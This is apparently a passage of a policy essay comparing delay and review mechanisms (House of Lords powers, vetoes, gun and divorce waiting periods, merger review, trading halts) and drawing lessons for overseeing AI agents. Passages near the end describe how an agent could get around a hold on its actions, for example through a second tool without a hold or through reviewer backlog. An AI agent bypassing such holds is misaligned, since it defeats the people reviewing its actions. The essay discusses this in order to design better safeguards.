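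The size of the majority against the government did not predict whether the Lords would win. Surprisingly, the Lords won more often on major policies than on minor ones. Russell thinks this is partly because the government could not always rely on its own MPs. When it tried to overturn a Lords amendment on religious hatred, it lost the vote in the Commons. In 2008, after the Lords voted against a plan to hold terrorist suspects for 42 days, the government dropped it. The Commons had passed the plan by only nine votes. This fits Bulmer's view of weak vetoes and divided majorities.

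The 40% figure reflects more than the power to delay. Peers choose their fights and probably avoid many they expect to lose. Governments also accept amendments because they improve a bill or because the public likes them, and the study cannot show how many they accepted just to save time. The study also covers only one Labour government, which had large majorities for most of the period.

As with presidential vetoes, counting defeats does not measure influence. Russell also counts the bills on which the Lords insisted on an amendment after the Commons had rejected it:

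| Period | Governing party | Defeats per year | Bills on which the Lords insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Labour | 75 | 4 |
| 1979–97 | Conservative | 11–15 | 3 |
| 1997–2001 | Labour | 24–27 | 5 |
| 2001–05 | Labour | 63 | 17 |
| 2005–07 | Labour | 43 | 11 |

In the 1970s the Lords defeated the government constantly but almost always gave way when the Commons disagreed. After 2001 they inflicted fewer defeats but held out much more often. Their legal powers were the same throughout, but in 1999 Parliament had removed most of the hereditary peers, who had made the Conservatives dominant in the Lords. No party has had a majority there since. In a 2007 survey, 76% of peers said that the reform had made the house more legitimate, and 86% said that peers had become more confident in demanding changes. The reform may not be the whole explanation, since shortly before it the Lords had insisted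 four times on changes to a bill about European elections.

Anderson (2022), in *Examining last session's record-breaking number of government defeats*, reports that the Lords defeated Boris Johnson's government 128 times in the 2021–22 session, more than in any earlier session. Anderson attributes this to a controversial programme and to a government that sometimes refused compromises earlier governments would probably have made. If so, the record partly reflects failed bargaining, and the Lords may have had less influence that year than in years with fewer defeats.

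### Why seven uses is a poor measure

Since 1911 only seven bills have become law without the Lords' consent under this procedure. The first three were the Government of Ireland Act 1914, the Welsh Church Act 1914 and the Parliament Act 1949. The others dealt with war crimes (1991), European elections (1999), the age of consent (2000) and hunting (2004).

Three other times, the government brought a bill back in a second session and the Lords then agreed to it. The Hansard Society adds that the Lords often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can overrule them, and that nobody can accurately estimate how often. The power to override the Lords therefore affects far more than seven bills.

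The power to delay can also influence ministers before a bill reaches Parliament. After 1997, ministers who wanted to introduce a bill had to give a cabinet committee a written "Lords Handling Strategy", which listed the likely objections in the Lords and a plan for each. If a minister could not convince colleagues that a measure would get through the Lords, it might never reach Parliament. Russell reports that ministers sometimes held concessions back from MPs so they could offer them to the peers. By contrast, surviving cabinet ministers from the 1970s told Russell that they had given the Lords little or no thought.

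Russell also cites a case study of the Identity Cards Bill of 2005–06. More than half of the government's substantive amendments responded to concerns that people outside the government had raised earlier, and most of them came from pressure in the Lords. In the 2007 survey, 54% of peers called amendments that the government makes under pressure very important, while 33% said the same of defeats. Peers may well exaggerate their own influence, but ministers wrote strategies for dealing with the Lords, which suggests that they could not ignore it.

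### Delays that failed or changed character

The Government of Ireland Act, one of the first two laws passed under the 1911 procedure, was meant to give Ireland its own parliament within the United Kingdom. The Lords rejected the bill in January and July 1913, and the Commons passed it for the third time in May 1914. Everyone could see roughly when the delay would end, and opponents in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, used the time to prepare. Nearly half a million people signed pledges against the bill in September 1912. Unionists formed a militia in early 1913 and smuggled in about 25,000 rifles in April 1914. By then, Irish nationalists had their own militia.

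The government offered to leave parts of Ulster out for a time. Because the original bill had to stay unchanged, the government put this offer in a separate bill, on which the parties could not agree. The original bill became law in September 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, but an act passed alongside it suspended it, and it never took effect. The delay had given the government's opponents time to build something close to a veto outside Parliament by threatening force.

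Louis XVI's vetoes ended in his removal. In late 1791 he vetoed decrees against nobles who had fled abroad and priests who refused an oath to the new constitution. In June 1792 he vetoed two more, one to deport such priests and one to set up a camp of 20,000 provincial guardsmen near Paris. A vetoed decree could become law only if the next two legislatures also passed it, and France was by then at war. A crowd broke into his palace on 20 June and demanded that he withdraw the vetoes, but he refused. Provincial guardsmen came to Paris anyway, and some of them joined the uprising of 10 August. The legislature suspended the king that day and gave the force of law to the decrees he had refused to sign.

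The vetoes were one of several causes of Louis XVI's overthrow. He had tried to flee Paris in 1791, and many people suspected him of siding with the enemy. But a delay of several years during a war gave his opponents a strong reason to remove him rather than wait, and a delay of several weeks would not have.

In India, state governors' power to delay bills came close to an absolute veto because it had no deadline. A governor, chosen by the central government, can sign a bill, return it to the state assembly or reserve it for the president of India. If the assembly passes a returned bill again, the governor may not refuse assent. But the constitution sets no time limit for any of these steps, so a governor can delay a bill by taking no action.

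The governor of Tamil Nadu, R. N. Ravi, had 12 bills awaiting a decision in 2023, the oldest from January 2020. After the state went to the Supreme Court, he refused assent to ten of them. The assembly passed the ten again within days, and he then referred them to the president. On 8 April 2025 two of the court's judges ruled that he had acted unlawfully. They treated the ten bills as having received assent, and gave governors one to three months, and the president three months, to act on bills.

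The president asked the Court for an advisory opinion on these questions. On 20 November 2025 five judges answered that courts could not set such deadlines or treat silence as assent. They also said that a governor who refuses to sign a bill must return it to the assembly, and that a court may order a governor to decide after a long and unexplained failure to act, but may not dictate the decision. The April judgment had set a time limit on the delay and let the bill proceed once the limit expired. The November opinion removed both rules, which leaves a state whose bill is stuck with the option of going to court.

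### Ways around the delay

Governments can often avoid a delay without breaking any rule, for example by declaring an emergency. In April 2025 the British government recalled Parliament on a Saturday to keep a steelworks running, and both houses passed its bill that day. The Lords could legally have delayed it but chose not to. In 2005, by contrast, when existing powers to detain terrorist suspects were about to lapse, the Lords defeated the government 18 times over the bill to replace them. The last sitting went on for a record 32 hours before the bill passed.

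Another way to avoid delay is to put a measure into an exempt category. The French constitution of 1791 exempted taxes from the king's veto, much as the Parliament Act limits the delay on money bills to a month. A government could try to pass controversial policies as money bills, but the Act defines them narrowly. The annual Finance Bill, which sets taxes, often fails to qualify because it also deals with tax administration. The Speaker, who is expected to be impartial, decides whether a bill qualifies, rather than the minister who wants it passed.

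An act can let ministers fill in or change the details later by regulation, known as delegated legislation, without bringing a new bill each time. The Lords have an absolute veto over these regulations, which formally gives them more power than they have over bills, but they have hardly ever used it. Russell counts one rejection in the twentieth century and two between 2000 and 2007, although only 23% of peers in the 2007 survey agreed that the Lords should not block regulations. Peers seem to find a veto harder to use than a delay, because it leaves the government no way to get its policy later.

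In 2015 the Lords voted to hold up regulations that would have cut tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. The government abandoned the cuts, but it also appointed Lord Strathclyde to lead a review of the Lords' powers. HuffPost UK's *'Mr Cameron's Poodle?'* observed that he had broken conventions himself. As Conservative leader in the Lords in 1999, he had declared the convention against rejecting regulations dead. His review recommended replacing the Lords' veto over regulations with a power to ask the Commons to think again, but the government never put this into law.

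The last way is to shorten the delay, as Labour did in 1949. That took the Commons two years and three rounds of public votes. A company that runs an AI agent can cut the hold on the agent's actions from an hour to thirty seconds by changing a setting, and reviewers may not find out until they miss something.

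## Natural experiments with waiting periods

When a legislature changes a waiting period, the date is on public record, so researchers can compare what people did before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment because the new law makes some people wait and not others, roughly as an experimenter would.

A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state introduces a waiting period for handguns and its gun homicides fall from 100 a year to 80. If they fell from 100 to 90 in similar states that didn't change their laws, the wait can explain only half of the drop. This subtraction, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the state would otherwise have followed the same path as the others, which nobody can check directly. The result therefore depends heavily on which states are used for comparison. To study Wisconsin's 2015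 repeal of its 48-hour handgun wait, for example, *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* compared the state with eight others that kept similar laws.

Comparing different states at a single moment gives weaker evidence, because their laws are not the only difference between them. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out that states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. In 2020 the rate of gun suicide in Wyoming was more than eleven times the rate in Massachusetts, but the states' laws may explain little of that gap.

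Waiting periods create two measurement problems of their own. People who know that a wait is coming can act before the law takes effect, which raises the number of actions beforehand and lowers it afterwards. A wait also pushes some actions past the end of the period researchers are measuring, so the number falls at first even if everyone eventually goes ahead.

Waiting periods for gun purchases and divorces mainly give people time to reconsider, while background checks and merger reviews give an authority time to investigate. These two kinds of delay fail in different ways.

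### Handguns

Handgun waiting periods in the United States typically last two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) suggests several ways such a short delay could save lives. Anger or despair may pass, the buyer may lose the opportunity to attack someone, and a person who wants a gun only for immediate violence may not bother to buy one.

They collected every change to state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. Counting the District of Columbia, 44 states had a waiting period at some point in those years, so they had many changes to compare. Their model adjusts for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age. They estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did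 not rise, so killers do not seem to have switched weapons.

The federal Brady Act allowed a second test. From February 1994 to November 1998 it required background checks on handguns sold by licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to give local police time to do them. Only 19 states got a new wait, because the rest already had one or could check buyers instantly. Congress chose the date, so the new waits are less likely to have been a response to these states' own crime rates. The estimate was again 17%, but it depends on adjusting for the background checks, which began at the same time in many of the same places. Without any adjustments, the estimate is about 10% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

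The effect on suicide is less certain. In their main model, Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7 to 11%. But the reduction disappears when they let each state have its own long-run trend and also adjust for economic and demographic changes. With the same adjustments, the estimated reduction in homicides remains but shrinks to about 12%.

The year-by-year estimates also give some reason for doubt. Gun homicides were about 4% lower than expected two years before a waiting period began, 7% lower one year before, 10% lower in the year of adoption and 16% lower the year after. We would also see this pattern if violence was already falling before the law. However, the early differences are small enough to be chance, and Luca and colleagues conclude that the effect starts with the law.

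*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) is a more direct challenge. It estimates the effects of six types of gun law from the fifth year after they take effect. For waiting periods, it finds a 1% fall in gun homicides, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the earlier estimate of 17%. It finds a 2% fall in gun suicides, with a range that also includes zero. Its estimate for all gun deaths is a 5% fall, larger than for either homicides or suicides, which suggests how imprecise these figures are.

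Other reviewers trust the suicide evidence more than the homicide evidence, whereas Luca and colleagues found nearly the reverse. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* says that waits may reduce gun suicides but that the evidence on homicides is limited. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a literature review that calls the evidence on gun suicides "moderate". A wait of a few days probably prevents some suicides, because attempts with a gun are much more often fatal than other attempts and a short crisis may pass. Luca and colleagues use their 17% figure to estimate that existing waits prevent 750 gun homicides a year, but that estimate is much less secure.

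### Divorce in South Korea

Changes of mind are easier to see in divorce, because courts record both the couples who ask for one and those who complete it. Until 2005, a South Korean couple who agreed to divorce could do so within hours. In March 2005 the Seoul Family Court introduced a one-week wait, and by May 2008, 46 of the country's 54 courts had a wait, most often three weeks. A national law then required three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else.

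Each court chose its own starting date, so Lee (2010), in *Projection Bias in Divorce*, could compare courts that had a waiting period with courts that did not yet have one. Completed divorces fell by about 4.7%, but the number of filings did not change. If couples had just found the wait a nuisance, fewer of them would have filed. The published version of the study, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), reports the same pattern. *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) also finds that more couples cancelled after filing.

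The waiting period merely postponed some divorces. Divorces were about 11% lower in the month when a court introduced its wait, 4% lower over the following six months, and 3% lower after that. The first month's drop includes couples who were still waiting. The lasting 3% drop is a better estimate of how many divorces the wait prevented, though some of those couples may have divorced years later. Filings were also about 4% higher in the two months before the wait began, because some couples rushed to avoid it.

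Lee reports a much larger fall, of about 20%, after the national law lengthened the wait to as much as three months. Postponement alone could account for a fall of this size, so it does not show that longer waits prevent more divorces. The data on completed divorces end in December 2008, only six months after the law took effect, and a couple with young children who filed in July could not divorce until October. Divorces like theirs are therefore missing from about half of those months.

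Lee considers two reasons why couples might change their minds. One is projection bias, the tendency to expect a present mood to last. A couple who file after a terrible week may feel differently three weeks later. The other reason is that couples learn something during the wait, perhaps from a counsellor. Many courts offered free counselling and shortened the wait for couples who took it.

Lee uses the seasons to separate the effect of impulses fading from the effect of couples learning more. The waiting period's effect was largest in August, when South Korea is hot and humid, and there was no significant effect from November to March. Lee argues that heat makes people more impulsive, whereas couples learn as much in winter as in summer. This test is clever but rather weak, because holidays and school terms also follow the seasons. The distinction matters for AI agents because they can use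 new information but do not have temporary bad moods that a delay would let pass.

### Divorce in China

Since 1 January 2021, Chinese couples who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. Both must then return within another 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. Besides delaying divorce, the rule gives a reluctant spouse a second chance to block it and treats couples who miss the deadline as if they had changed their minds.

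Caixin's *Divorces Fall by Half in China After ‘Cooling Off’ Rule Takes Effect* (2021) reports 296,000 registered divorces in the first quarter of 2021, down 51.6% from a year earlier. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the wait. Couples who applied on 1 January could not finish until the end of the month, so the quarter contains only about two months of divorces. Other couples had hurried to divorce in December, before the rule took effect. The New York Times (2021) describes an engineer in Shanghai who could not get an appointment that month and searched online for someone who could arrange a divorce within a day.

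The comparison year, 2020, was also unusual. Registered divorces had already fallen from more than a million in the first quarter of 2019 to 612,000 in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic began and there was no waiting period.

Over the whole of 2021 couples registered 2.14 million divorces, about 43% fewer than in 2020, according to Cao (2022), in *'Cooling-off' period credited for drop in divorces*. But registered divorces do not include those that go through a court, which a spouse can use when the other refuses. South China Morning Post's *China ends 9-year decline in new marriages in 2023* gives court figures for 2022, and Eastmoney's *上半年婚姻数据出炉 “离结比”继续走高* (2026) gives them for 2024. Li (2025), in *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*, gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. Adding and subtracting these official figures produces the following picture, in millions of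 couples:

| Year | Registered divorces | Court divorces | All divorces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.14 | 0.70 | 2.84 |
| 2022 | 2.10 | 0.78 | 2.88 |
| 2023 | 2.59 | 1.02 | 3.61 |
| 2024 | 2.62 | 0.89 | 3.51 |

Total divorces rose by 24% in three years while the waiting-period rule stayed the same, so some of the early fall must have been due to postponement, disruption from the pandemic, or both. Court divorces rose by almost half between 2021 and 2023, which suggests that some couples went to court to avoid the wait, although courts may also have been clearing a backlog.

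Registered divorces have continued to rise. Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026) gives first-half totals of 1.27 million in 2024, 1.33 million in 2025 and 1.38 million in 2026. There were 2.08 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026), compared with 1.58 million in the same months of 2021.

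Even so, the divorce rate has not returned to its earlier level. It was 3.36 per thousand people in 2019, 2.01 in 2021 and 2.5 in 2024. The wait may account for part of the decline. But the number of new marriages has more than halved since 2013, and fewer new marriages eventually mean fewer divorces.

*The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (2024) estimates that the rule prevents about 2.6 million registered divorces a year, which is more than the entire fall from 4.04 million in 2019 to 2.10 million in 2022. The national estimate uses only seven yearly figures, and it counts 2020 as half affected by the rule, although the waiting period had not yet begun. The rule also took effect throughout China on the same day, which left no provinces without it for comparison. South Korea's 3% figure is far more believable because the start there was staggered.

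Officials in the city of Guiyang said roughly a quarter of couples dropped their divorce applications during the wait, the South China Morning Post reported. Without knowing how many applied again or went to court, we can't tell how many of those marriages survived.

Preventing a divorce is also not always good. South Korean judges can shorten or waive the wait in cases of domestic violence. Chinese critics say their country's rule does too little to address such cases, and a violent spouse has a strong motive to withdraw the application.

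### Cancelling a purchase

Consumer law often puts the delay after the decision. In the United States, a buyer who signs a contract with a door-to-door salesman can usually cancel within three business days. The law professor Jeff Sovern studied these cooling-off rights and found that buyers seldom used them.

Perhaps most buyers were happy with what they bought. But cancelling also takes effort, and a buyer who has forgotten about the right, or never understood it, keeps the purchase. A gun buyer has to come back to the shop to collect the gun, and a Chinese couple have to come back to the registry, so nothing happens if they stay away. A purchase from a salesman goes ahead unless the buyer acts on a change of heart.

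This makes the two kinds of delay hard to compare. A wait that requires people to return will stop some who still want to go ahead but never get round to it, whereas a right to cancel will fail to stop some who have changed their minds. If the action is irreversible, failing to stop it is usually the worse mistake.

### Background checks that run out of time

A licensed gun dealer in the United States has to ask the FBI's background check system whether the buyer may legally own a gun. The answer normally comes within minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that if the FBI needs longer, it has three business days, after which the dealer may go ahead with the sale even without an answer. The wait is meant to allow time to find a court or police record, not to let the buyer calm down.

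In April 2015 a man tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. He had recently admitted to possessing drugs, which should have disqualified him. The FBI examiner looking for details of the admission contacted the wrong police agency, the three days passed, and the dealer sold him the gun. In June he murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director, James Comey, said the following month that the sale should not have gone ahead.

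The check was still unfinished when the attack took place, about two months after the sale. A wait a few days longer, which people often cite the case to support, would have helped only if the examiner had used the extra time to contact the right agency. Requiring a completed check before any sale would have prevented this one however slow the examiner was, but it would also have blocked legitimate buyers whose records were missing or confused.

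The FBI can continue a check after the sale. If it then finds that the buyer is not allowed to own a gun, it asks the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to get the gun back. The FBI sends thousands of these requests in most years. In each case, the FBI has identified the buyer as prohibited too late, and agents have to find an armed person and recover a gun that the dealer could have kept in the shop.

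### Merger review

Before 1976, American companies that feared an antitrust case could merge quietly and hope their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* says people called these "midnight mergers". They were irreversible in practice because undoing them cost too much.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 moved the review to before the merger. Companies planning a deal above a certain size have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, and then usually wait 30 days. If the agency handling the case wants more information, it can demand documents and data in a "second request", and the companies then have to wait until 30 days after they supply the material. When the wait ends, they can close the deal unless the agency gets a federal court order to stop it.

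Merger review and gun checks therefore have the same default, but missing information has opposite effects. In a gun check, the three days keep running even if the FBI cannot find a record, which benefits the buyer. In merger review, the second 30 days do not start until the company hands over its documents. The company wants to go ahead and holds most of the evidence, so the rule gives it a reason to hand them over quickly.

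Agencies rarely block a merger. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, explains that companies usually restructure a challenged merger, for instance by selling part of the business, rather than abandon it. Companies may also never propose a deal that they expect the agencies to challenge. The number of blocked mergers is therefore a poor measure of the agencies' influence, just as the number of vetoes is a poor measure of a president's influence.

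Removing the review gives a better measure of its effect. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes how Congress passed amendments in 2000 that raised the minimum size for notification from $15 million to $50 million. When the amendments took effect in 2001, many deals that would have needed a review no longer did. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared these newly exempt deals with others before and after the change. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to companies' response to weaker scrutiny.

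The agencies kept the power to challenge exempt mergers. Such a merger can still break antitrust law, and a court can still stop it or undo it. But the agencies lost the notification and the waiting period, and without those they hardly ever used that power. We cannot tell from the study how much each mattered, because the exemption removed both at once. An agency that received notice but had no waiting period might have caught some deals in time, though it would have had to rush.

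Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, fairly objects that a rise in mergers does not show whether competition suffered, since two small competitors may merge to run a better business together. Wollmann later answered this objection for one industry, kidney dialysis. Microeconomic Insights reports that exempt mergers between dialysis providers concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care, while the agencies dealt effectively with those that companies had to report. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost about $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion.

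Evidence from the stock market supports the same conclusion. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that when a company makes an acquisition below the threshold, both its own shares and its competitors' shares do better than after other mergers. If the merger only made the company more efficient, its competitors should suffer. Competitors gain if the merger lets all of the companies charge more, although their shares may also rise because investors guess that one of them will be the next to receive an offer.

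Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, because patients need treatment several times a week and cannot travel far for it. But *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that the vast majority of American mergers and acquisitions now take place without an antitrust review. Congress exempted small deals on the assumption that they could do only small harm. That assumption fails when the market is a single town. It would also fail for an AI agent whose owner exempted actions that cost little money, since deleting a file costs almost nothing but can do serious harm.

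### How people get around a wait

People who wanted to avoid these waits mostly did so legally. Companies made acquisitions that were too small to report. Gun buyers can often avoid the check by buying from a private seller, because federal law does not regulate private sales. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have extended background checks to most private handgun sales. Before South Korea's national law, some courts had no wait, and couples could file where either of them lived or had a legal domicile. The national law made the wait the same everywhere, so couples could no longer avoid it by choosing a different court.

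Rushing to act before a rule takes effect is the least serious of these bypasses, because it can happen only once. In South Korea it moved a few filings forward by a month or two. Exemptions and alternative routes remain open, and more people may use them as they become better known. Wollmann's results show how much behaviour can change when an exemption is worth a lot of money to people with good lawyers.

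Letting the time run out is different because nobody has to plan it. The Charleston gunman did not need to know about the three-day rule, because an overworked examiner and an incomplete record were enough for the time to run out. Adding staff makes this less likely, but only changing the default or the rule that starts the clock prevents it entirely.

An AI agent could get around a hold in most of the same ways. It might have a second tool that does the same job without a hold, much as couples had a second court. A dangerous action could also get through simply because the reviewer has a long queue. The agent wouldn't need to intend any of this, since an agent looking for the fastest way to finish a task will tend to find the route without a wait.

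### Which kind of wait suits software

The evidence on waiting periods for guns and divorces offers little support for simply making an agent pause. To the extent that those waits work, they do so because people's feelings change over days or weeks without anyone intervening, whereas an agent does not calm down by waiting. Many AI models generate text with some randomness, so an agent might decide differently after a pause, but the change would be due to chance and could as easily turn a good decision into a bad one as the reverse.

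A pause is more useful if the agent gets new information during it, such as a message that the database is in use, or if a person or second AI system reviews the action without having followed the agent's reasoning. South Korean counselling may have worked a little like this, but these methods more closely resemble the work of the FBI examiner and the merger lawyer, who use the time to gather information.

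A delay may still help the person who instructs an agent. Somebody angry enough to delete a shared project once had to open the folders and remove the files, which took time and offered chances to stop. An agent can do it seconds after a one-sentence request. A hold on deletions would restore some of that time, and the evidence on divorce suggests that a small share of people would use it to change their minds. It also suggests that when the hold ends, the agent should delete nothing unless the person has confirmed the request again, because few people bother to cancel.

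For everything else, merger review is the better model in most respects. The agencies learn about a deal before it happens, get the evidence they ask for, and can go to a court that can stop it. But they have weeks for each case and receive at most a few thousand notifications in a typical year, and no company could review its agents' actions at that pace.

Gun background checks are much closer to software in volume and speed. A computer settles most of them within minutes, and examiners review the buyers whose records are unclear. A company could check its agents' actions the same way but start the waiting period only when the reviewer has the necessary evidence, which would avoid the weakness that let the Charleston sale through. The agent, or the company that runs it, would then lose time whenever it failed to explain an action. But a reviewer could keep asking for more evidence and never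 decide, as the Indian governors did with bills they disliked, so the reviewer would need a deadline too.

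## Trading halts in automated markets

Exchanges solve the deadline problem by fixing the length of most pauses in advance, usually at a few minutes. Exchanges have to act quickly because computers now do most of the trading and can place thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. US exchanges introduced their first automatic halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have since added shorter ones. Trading halts are probably the longest record of people imposing pauses on machines that act faster than people can.

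### Four ways to stop trading

A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Each stock then reopens with an auction, in which the exchange matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Newsquawk's *US equity market circuit breakers* (2025) lists the same thresholds for stock index futures, which are contracts for betting on a whole index. The 13% halt for futures does not apply after 3:25 p.m.

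Single stocks have a price band, which works in steps:

1. A computer calculates the stock's average price over the last five minutes and sets a band around it, typically 5% either way. If the average is $50, the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50.
2. If buyers or sellers push against the edge of the band, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
3. If the pressure eases within 15 seconds, trading carries on as normal.
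4. If it doesn't, all US exchanges pause the stock for five minutes. Traders can still place and cancel orders, but the exchanges don't match them.
5. The stock reopens with an auction.

Moise (2023) explains that the 15-second stage is for momentary shortages of buyers or sellers, while the five-minute stage is for price moves that have a real cause.

The Chicago futures exchange CME also has a much shorter automatic pause. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next, so the price can collapse without anyone making a new decision to sell. In 2010, CME's software paused trading in its main stock index future, the E-mini S&P 500, for five seconds if it detected that these orders were about to move the price by more than six points. The market then reopened with whatever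 new orders had come in. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes a newer CME pause, triggered when prices move too far too fast. Overnight, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour pauses trading for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

Finally, a broker can have a kill switch for its own software, which cancels all of its waiting orders and blocks new ones. An employee can press it, or the firm can set it to trigger when losses pass a limit. The halt has no fixed length and lasts until somebody at the firm turns the software back on. The switch is therefore a power to stop trading rather than to delay it, though it can't reverse completed trades. Brokers also have automatic checks on individual orders. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), a proposal by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission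 (CFTC), notes that rules from 2012 already required futures brokers to screen orders against risk limits by computer.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The main early account is *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

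At 2:32 a fund manager's algorithm started selling E-mini contracts. It had sold about 35,000 by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the regulators' final report. At 2:45:28 several traders sold a combined 1,100 contracts, and the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. CME's software paused trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that the E-mini reopened at 1056.75 and reached 1097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4%.

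The pause plausibly ended the fall, since selling eased and buying picked up straight afterwards. The recovery began before the fund manager's algorithm stopped selling at 2:51, so the end of that selling didn't trigger it.

But the software pauses trading only after the price has fallen or risen very sharply, when a reversal is most likely anyway. Bargain hunters might have arrived at 2:45:33 even without a pause. The same software had paused E-mini trading several times in autumn 2008, in similar conditions. Comparing all these pauses with sharp falls that narrowly missed the trigger would provide much better evidence than a single rebound.

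Even if the five-second pause worked, it was only long enough for other computers and traders already at their screens to respond. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short if major news caused a fall.

The pause also covered only futures. Individual stocks had a second shortage of buyers, which began at about 2:45. Some fell to one cent because the only remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", which dealers post to meet a formal duty to quote, at prices so low that they do not expect anyone to accept. Some stocks were still selling at stub quotes between 2:50 and 2:55, well after the E-mini had begun to recover.

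The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism that slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move, while other exchanges kept trading the same stock at full speed. Some people told the regulators that this made the crash worse, because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers instead of waiting in New York. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling. The preliminary report did not settle the dispute, but the single-stock pauses that began in June 2010 apply to all US exchanges at once, so orders cannot avoid a pause by going to another exchange.

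The market-wide halt did not trigger that day because its thresholds were too high. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), a blog post by the US stock exchange IEX, describes how the thresholds later came down and the S&P 500 replaced the narrower Dow Jones index.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC order penalising the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code activated it. The old code originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the part that counted how much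 had been filled and never retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

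Knight in effect had a 90-minute delay in which to find the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old code. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that kind.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

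Knight also had no procedure for halting the router or for deciding when to disconnect it from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Automatic triggers seem necessary when events move too fast for people to respond, as in the flash crash, when nobody could have noticed, judged and stopped a half-second fall. Knight is a less clear case because forty-five minutes is long enough for a person to disconnect a router, but its staff had no rule telling them to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. An automatic limit would have stopped the router sooner, but an employee with clear authority to disconnect it might have saved most of the money. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for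 some strategies in one of its trading groups, which makes the lack of one on the router harder to excuse.

An automatic trigger also has to measure the right thing. Price bands respond to prices, but Knight's error was in the number of orders. The SEC counts 37 stocks, out of 154, whose price moved by more than 10% and in which Knight made up over half of the trading. A price trigger would probably have missed many of the others. The SEC suggests a simpler check that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. A similar check for an AI agent might compare the number of files it deletes in a minute with what the user asked for.

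### Whether pauses calm a market

A single crash can't show whether pauses work, but researchers have studied thousands of pauses. Their effect is hard to measure because exchanges pause stocks that are already in trouble. These stocks will look more volatile than others even if the pause helps.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared paused stocks with the same stocks before the pause rule existed. In the 2017 draft, they started with 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014 and kept the 195 that had enough trading before and after the pause. They matched these with 1,755 occasions from January 2009 to May 2010 when a stock's price moved by more than 5% in five minutes without a trading pause.

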